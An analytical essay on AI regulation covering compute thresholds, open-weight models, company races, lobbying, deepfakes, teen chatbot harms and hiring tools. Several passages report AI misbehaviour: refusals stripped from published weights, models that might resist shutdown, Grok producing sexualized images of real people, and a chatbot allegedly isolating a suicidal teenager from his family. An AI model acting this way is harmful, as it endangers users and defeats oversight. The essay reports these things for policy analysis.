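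Lawmakers could instead make the threshold fall automatically as efficiency improves. If it started at 10²⁶ and fell by a factor of six each year, it would reach 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. A run of that size would cost about $650,000 at the same prices, so the law would have to supervise university laboratories and very small firms. The most serious problem with using computation to control a dangerous ability is that lawmakers must choose between a fixed threshold that soon misses the ability and a falling one that ends up covering almost everyone.

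Existing laws change more slowly than that. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and the AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators adopt a new figure during 2027, it will normally apply from January 2028. With sixfold progress, a figure that was right when the department recommended it would be six times too high by then.

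*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's law for years. It also defends the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws. That defense is reasonable if the evidence comes from the models that matter, but a threshold that exempts most of a leading company's models makes this less likely.

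### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a safeguard overnight, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order it to do any of these things. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy them, run the model offline and never accept an update. They can also remove the model's refusals with further training, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computation.

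A car recall works because each car has a registered owner who wants the brakes fixed. Nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model, and those who want it for crime won't delete it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. A court could have ordered Meta to stop distributing the file, but the order would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

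So a rule on open-weight models has to work before publication, because a mistaken release is permanent. Afterwards, a rule can only affect what people do with the models, and the most worrying users are those who ignore such rules. But open-weight models also help competition and let researchers examine how a model works, so whether governments should restrict publication remains an open question.

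### What a few months' delay is worth

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons rely on tests, which developers can tune their models to do well on, so the gap in ordinary work may be larger. They also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released.

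Anthropic tried to make use of such a gap in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to help them secure their software. No law required this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

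The chosen organizations therefore had about two months before the public got a restricted version. For defense, the time until criminals can run an equally good model without safeguards matters more. That time is three months if open-weight models are three months behind, but it might be ten if Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the trend.

Suppose software makers need one month to find and fix the flaws. Home computers update automatically, so half of those still vulnerable then install the fix each month, while hospitals take a year to update half of their equipment. The table shows the share of each that would still be vulnerable when criminals get the model. The rates are made up, but hospitals do update much more slowly than home computers.

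| Head start | Home computers still vulnerable | Hospital equipment still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 89% |
| 10 months | 0.2% | 59% |

A delay is valuable for software that updates itself but does little for equipment that doesn't. It can even leave the hospital worse off, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox this way. A program like Glasswing produces a great many fixes at once, and the case for resilience is that the hospital needs money and staff during the delay to install them.

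### Few companies, traceable chips and hosted services

Supporters of rules on developers can answer much of this. Very few companies reach the frontier (Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States), and Anthropic's spending suggests that getting there first is becoming more expensive. If regulators watch those few, they will learn about a new danger before it spreads. That is a strong argument for rules on companies, but only as an early warning, because the cost of matching last year's frontier keeps falling. A growing number of developers can therefore repeat a dangerous result, even though no more of them can produce it first.

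Chips are also easier to trace than software. They are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place or closely connected. With the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so a government would be looking for about one chip in 600. For 10²⁵ operations, it would be looking for about 3,200 chips, or one in 6,000.

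On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, since unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶, which is still a large and conspicuous project. If he is right, inspectors today could detect an attempt to copy Fable 5. After two more years of sixfold progress, they would be looking for fewer than 1,000 chips.

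Most people use AI through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, whose operator can monitor conversations, check ages and obey court orders. For harms to ordinary customers, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to depend on it, it hardly matters that a few enthusiasts run their own models at home. Hacking is different because a few attackers can do most of the damage, and they can choose the model with the fewest restrictions. Many would still have to rent computing power to run a large open-weight model, and a law could require cloud companies to identify their customers and cut off those who attack others. Such a law would not stop attackers who own enough chips, including governments.

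## Do competition and lobbying defeat the rules?

A law that covers the right companies can still fail, because they may earn more by breaking it than they lose in fines, or they may have enough political influence to weaken it. Critics of the industry's economics expect both. The two problems are easier to judge separately, because a rule that ends a race between companies can serve their interests, which gives them less reason to lobby against it.

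### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies are each preparing to release a model, and each can either spend months testing it or skip most of the testing. If both test thoroughly, each earns $400 million. If both skip most of the testing, accidents and lost customers reduce that to $200 million each. If only one skips it, that company reaches customers first and earns $500 million, while the other earns $100 million.

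| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **A is hasty** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A earns more by being hasty, whatever B does. Haste raises A's earnings from 4 to 5 if B is careful, and from 1 to 2 if B is hasty. The same is true for B, so both companies hurry and earn 2 each, although each would earn 4 if both were careful.

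Now suppose a law fines companies for haste. They weigh the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected fine is 1.5 for both companies, a hasty company earns 3.5 against a careful rival, while a careful one would earn 4. Against a hasty rival, a hasty company earns 0.5, while a careful one would earn 1. Any expected fine above 1 makes care more profitable whatever the rival does. Both companies are then careful and pay no fine, and each earns 4, twice what it earned without the law. A company might therefore sincerely ask for such a law, though Vertesi and colleagues would suspect that the request was a decoy.

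If the same fine applies only to A, then A is careful and earns 1, while B is hasty and earns 5. The outcome therefore depends on which companies the rule covers. The partial rule may still do some good, since one hasty company may cause fewer accidents than two. But if A's customers all move to B, the public may be no safer, and A has a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

The fine also has to be large. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed $400 million for the expected fine to exceed $100 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from lawsuits and bad publicity. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, and even a one-in-four chance of paying that would be enough.

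Whether a regulator catches violations depends on its own incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models an AI race under Hadfield and Clark's proposal that private regulators supervise developers. A regulator in the model can pay for good tests, or save the money and catch nobody. Developers see which it has chosen before they decide how safe to be.

Paying private regulators a bounty for each violation they find doesn't work. Once a regulator's tests are good enough to deter developers from breaking the rules, it finds no violations, earns no bounties, and stops paying for the tests. Bova and colleagues would instead pay every regulator except those that miss a violation they should have caught. The government would still need its own inspectors to find what the private regulators missed. The scheme can also slow harmless work when the real risk is low.

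### When a rule covers only part of the supply chain

Often a developer trains a model and a different company, a specialist such as a maker of medical software, adapts it and sells the finished product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a weak rule that covers only the specialist can make the product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. If the two companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally, then with no rule each adds 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5.

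A law then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4 even without help, so it does no safety work. It loses a little revenue but saves more in costs. The specialist does all the work, stops at 0.4 and makes very little money.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
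|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, with strong enough rules on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without a law. A promise between them would not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. This is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. They also prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

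Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar chain and finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money. They can reduce accidents by training the AI model on more safety data, but returns diminish, so an agency might need four times as much data to halve its losses.

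Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety, generally more than would maximize the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer is more likely to spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency and it can't recover the full value in fees. A minimum standard for either the developer or the agencies never lowers safety in the model, and raises it if the standard requires more than they would have done anyway. A very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market.

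The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when the developer does less to make its model safe. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up the difference until they reach the level of safety that suits them. In the other, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, unless a law forces it to add more. Tsoy's assumption seems reasonable for a travel agency, which can probably teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but less reasonable for a hospital that has bought a model with a hidden flaw, since the hospital may have no means of finding it.

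Both models assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and neither model includes rival developers, so neither tests the race between A and B. In both models, a well-chosen minimum standard for developers can raise safety, which is a reason not to rely only on rules for the hospitals, employers and banks that use AI.

### How developers changed their own promises

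Developers' safety frameworks give some evidence about the effects of competition, because until 2026 companies could change them without breaking any law on frontier models. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers and said it would handle it through other policies.

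Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since 2023, the policy had required the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, which is nearly the same as A's reasoning in the example. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities. In return, it promised regular public reports on risk.

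Companies also strengthened some commitments. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might resist attempts to shut them down. Anthropic also chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Companies therefore don't always rush, perhaps because a disaster would hurt them too, or because some of their employees and customers care about safety. But they weakened the promises that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage in a race, such as a promise to pause while rivals continued.

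California's law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers may still change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fines for breaking commitments may therefore encourage companies to make weaker ones. Publishing the changes lets customers and legislators object, but it doesn't stop a company from loosening its framework when a rival does.

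### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

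An agreement without penalties does not change the payoffs in the example, so each company would still gain 1 by breaking it. The agreement could hold if the companies expect to compete for years and can see one another cheat. A company that breaks it this year earns 5 instead of 4. If its rival rushes from then on, both earn 2 a year, so the company that cheated loses 2 every year afterwards. It therefore has little reason to cheat unless it thinks that one year's lead will let it win the race for good.

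So the companies need a measure they can all check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also disclosed how little computation most Claude models had needed. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. It would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. His objection to the measure is serious because companies that can't detect cheating have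 little reason to keep to the limits themselves.

Such an agreement could also raise legal problems. Dean Ball, who joined Ramakrishnan in arguing for regulating companies rather than models, warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers may risk breaking antitrust law even by sharing safety information directly. He thinks a government agency or private body would have to act as an intermediary. A joint promise to hold back better products looks riskier still. Developers that stayed out, including Chinese ones, would be in the same position as B when only A faced the fine.

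### How much do companies shape the rules?

If voluntary limits are fragile, they need a government willing to enforce them. The most systematic attempt to catalog the industry's influence is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026). It sorts methods of influence into 27 types and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Of 75 Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, 64 contained at least one instance.

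That is less overwhelming than it sounds, because the definition is very broad. The 27 types include lobbying, bribery and hiring former officials, but also exaggerating what a product can do and complaining about unfair rules. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the largest category was evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A company that ignores copyright law may do a great deal of harm without capturing a regulator.

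The method has other weaknesses. The remaining 25 articles came from a collection the researchers chose because it dealt with capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those and in only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles made a large difference. Two people read each article separately and at first recorded exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100, though they later agreed on a final list after discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they cannot show whether any of these methods changed a rule, but their study is useful as a list of methods to look for.

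Companies' comments to regulators provide a more direct test. American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them. One fear is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments sent to ten federal agencies. After adjusting for comment length, it found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

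This counts against one form of capture. But Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, not what officials did with it, and they cite earlier research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that can meet officials privately may be able to influence them without citing sources in its public comments.

People who fear capture also disagree about the remedy. Kak and West want checks that companies do not run themselves. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes that legislatures should mostly not write AI laws, because large technology companies will shape them. He would rely on general law, such as liability for injury and bans on fraud, which judges can apply to new technology case by case. Companies would find it harder to lobby for special treatment under such law. But a judgment-proof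 company, which cannot pay the damages it owes, would have little reason to be careful.

Ball also opposes a single central regulator. He would let developers choose among government-authorized private certifiers, and would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Developers may choose the most lenient certifier, which is also the main weakness of Hadfield and Clark's scheme, so Ball's plan includes safeguards against lax certification.

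### Delay in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission explained that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

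Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, places more blame on technology companies. In a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, it says that years of pressure from these companies reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. Both explanations may be partly right. Companies supply many of the experts who write European technical standards, so the industry can slow a law down without persuading politicians.

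Governments can also race each other. A country that thinks strict rules will send investment abroad is in A's position, and no one can fine the other countries. Birhane and colleagues found that the articles in which officials repeated the industry's view most often also contained arguments about competitiveness. Officials who believe those arguments may weaken a rule without any improper influence.

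However, the Commission's proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the power to fine their developers took effect on schedule. This suggests that lobbying did not simply defeat the AI Act, since the rules on the most powerful companies would have been an obvious target.

### Washington's fight over state laws

In the United States, the main fight has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI says this moratorium would have replaced the state laws "with essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

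In November 2025, House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), and President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). That attempt failed too. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate's Republican leader called the measure controversial, and describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state laws. Donors concerned about AI safety were funding the opponents of preemption. Trump's executive order followed in December, but an order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

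They then began to offer something in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. The draft would also have created federal duties for frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* considers the most important part for many companies.

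Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft AI regulation bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

By September, Senate negotiators were considering stronger federal rules in exchange for preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would have overridden state AI laws, but would also have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, a power that no state has. A little over a year earlier, the offer in return for preemption had been almost nothing. Although this was only a draft, the change is hard to explain if the industry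 controls Congress.

A federal law would hold every American developer to the same rule. But the state laws already reach companies well beyond each state's borders, because few developers can do without the markets in California and New York. In the two-company example, if Congress replaced an expected fine of 1.5 with one of 0.5, both companies would go back to being hasty, even though the law would cover every developer.

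The states' record supports both sides. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws despite opposition. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state legislation up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirrored what the industry was already doing, became law. Writing existing practice into law has some value, because a company can no longer abandon it quietly, but it also means that the laws have so far required little that the leading developers strongly resisted.

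### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

The industry also tried to influence who was elected to legislatures. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A super PAC is an American campaign group that may spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network is Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation.

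Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost his primary for Congress in June. He said afterwards that the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue, but it may also have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring such bills.

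Leading the Future was more cautious after that. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network still had $34 million in cash at its last report. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If so, voters could not easily tell who was paying for the advertisements.

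Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their largest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million. The groups' candidates won safe races, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

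Election results are a limited test of influence, though, because money given to a candidate who is certain to win may still buy a sympathetic hearing later. The companies could also spend far more than $250 million, which is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest in capital projects every three hours at this year's rate.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Any bill it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Opponents can still challenge state laws in court or ask legislatures to weaken them, as they did with New York's fines. But they need Congress to remove all the laws at once, and every attempt there has failed so far, even when sponsors offered federal rules in exchange.

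## What rules have done about deepfakes, chatbots and hiring tools

A law passed despite lobbying still has to change what companies do. Sexual deepfakes, chatbots that talk to teenagers and software that screens job applicants offer some early evidence on whether laws do this, because each has identifiable victims and at least one rule in force.

### Grok and the fake nudes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its X account. Requests rose sharply on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimated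 that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher total, about 3 million over 11 days, partly because it also counts images of men and children. The group found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies about 23,000 altogether. With only 101 such images in the sample, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

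Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. On January 8 X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Later that week X said nobody would be able to use Grok's account to put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

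X may have been reacting to regulators, advertisers or public disgust, and the dates fit all three. The law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* notes that X also announced a block on generating such images in places where they are illegal, which suggests that the law mattered. The outrage was worldwide, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to follow national borders.

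The new limits applied to Grok's account on X, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private. In June, Hutchinson reported that users could still get fake nudes from Grok (*X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, 2026). The same month, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

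### Investigations without a verdict

British law covers only part of what Grok does. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post, but leaves out some chatbots whose users talk only to the machine. Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, which left X as the only target, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

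That investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Its questions have already led X to close a gap that let some users see pornography without proving their age, though Ofcom acknowledged that this problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok.

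The European Commission's investigation of X was also undecided in December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X had in effect decided for itself which of its services to assess. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules when it has not enforced this requirement.

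Since December 2, 2026, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has barred providers from offering AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the afternoon the rule took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudify" sites were still online (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Those sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

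One day is far too short a test, but the only site that seemed to have disappeared was under Estonian law, which suggests that a ban works faster on businesses within a European country's reach. The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, since it can find those companies even when it can't find a site's owner.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

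The United States passed a narrower law in May 2025. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites as soon as it took effect. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline.

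This duty is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. It can help someone whose former partner has posted a fake nude of them, if they know about it. It would have done much less against Grok, which could post about 547,000 more sexualized images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one, at the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate of 190 a minute. The duty also doesn't cover images that their maker keeps or shares privately.

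Minnesota went further and banned the technology for making such images. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, no admirer of Musk, thinks the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment. Techdirt also notes that police have arrested people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after reports from X. Prosecutors can therefore pursue some users even where the law on developers is unsettled.

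### Did the images move elsewhere?

People who want fake nudes can get them elsewhere. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, in which seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman on request. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. Many such tools run on open-weight models, so anyone who loses access to one can set up another.

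That makes it easy for users to move, but it doesn't show that they did. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the nudify business was already worth up to $36 million a year before the Grok episode. To measure displacement, researchers would need image counts from Grok and the other services before and after January 2026, and many of those images are private.

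Restricting Grok probably prevented many images. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than pictures, but the gap between that figure and Grok's several million images suggests that most of Grok's users were using a free feature in an app they already had open. Many of them would not have looked for a specialist site, but a determined harasser would, so the restriction offers that person's victim little protection.

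### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

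No one knows how many young people are in similar danger. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people of all ages. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help from it.

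California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

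By then the companies had already made most of their best-known changes.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds pop-ups pointing to a suicide hotline and promises stricter settings for minors |
| August and September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls and announces a system for estimating users' ages |
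| October and November 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243; two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | OpenAI begins using its age estimates in ChatGPT |

The order of events suggests that lawsuits and publicity influenced Character.AI more than SB 243 did. The company announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, almost a year before the governor signed the law. Its later ban on open-ended chat for minors went well beyond what California required. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, so the prospect of stricter laws may have influenced it too.

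SB 243's special duties to minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so by itself the law gives a company some reason not to find out. OpenAI chose to estimate users' ages anyway, which also suggests that it was more worried about another lawsuit, more bad press or the federal inquiry than about the law.

Lawsuits also put legal pressure on companies, and in this case older law took effect faster than new law. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling gave other families a better chance of getting a hearing. But the case settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, so other companies learned little about what the law requires of them. The case also began only after a child had died. SB 243, by contrast, applies even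 to operators that nobody has sued, and it would stop OpenAI or Character.AI from dropping its crisis procedure once the publicity faded.

It is harder to say how much safer teenagers are. In OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91%. That is a real improvement in the replies, though OpenAI wrote the test and decided what was acceptable. Age estimates will misclassify some users, and a 15-year-old who can no longer talk to a character on one service can try another service, perhaps one with no safeguards.

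### New York's law on hiring software

A rejected job applicant seldom learns whether a person or a program made the decision. In a lawsuit over age discrimination, the software company Workday told a court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications over the period in dispute. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, had three open-weight language models rank résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favored names associated with white people 85% of the time, but the experiment did not test products that employers were using.

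New York City tried to expose such bias. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones and can accumulate daily.

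The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not require employers to fix or stop using a tool with a low ratio. It relies on publication to embarrass employers and alert applicants who might sue under existing discrimination law. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested for the bias alleged in the Workday case.

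For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

Nobody can tell from outside whether the other 373 were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that bases half its decision on the score and half on an interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 51%.

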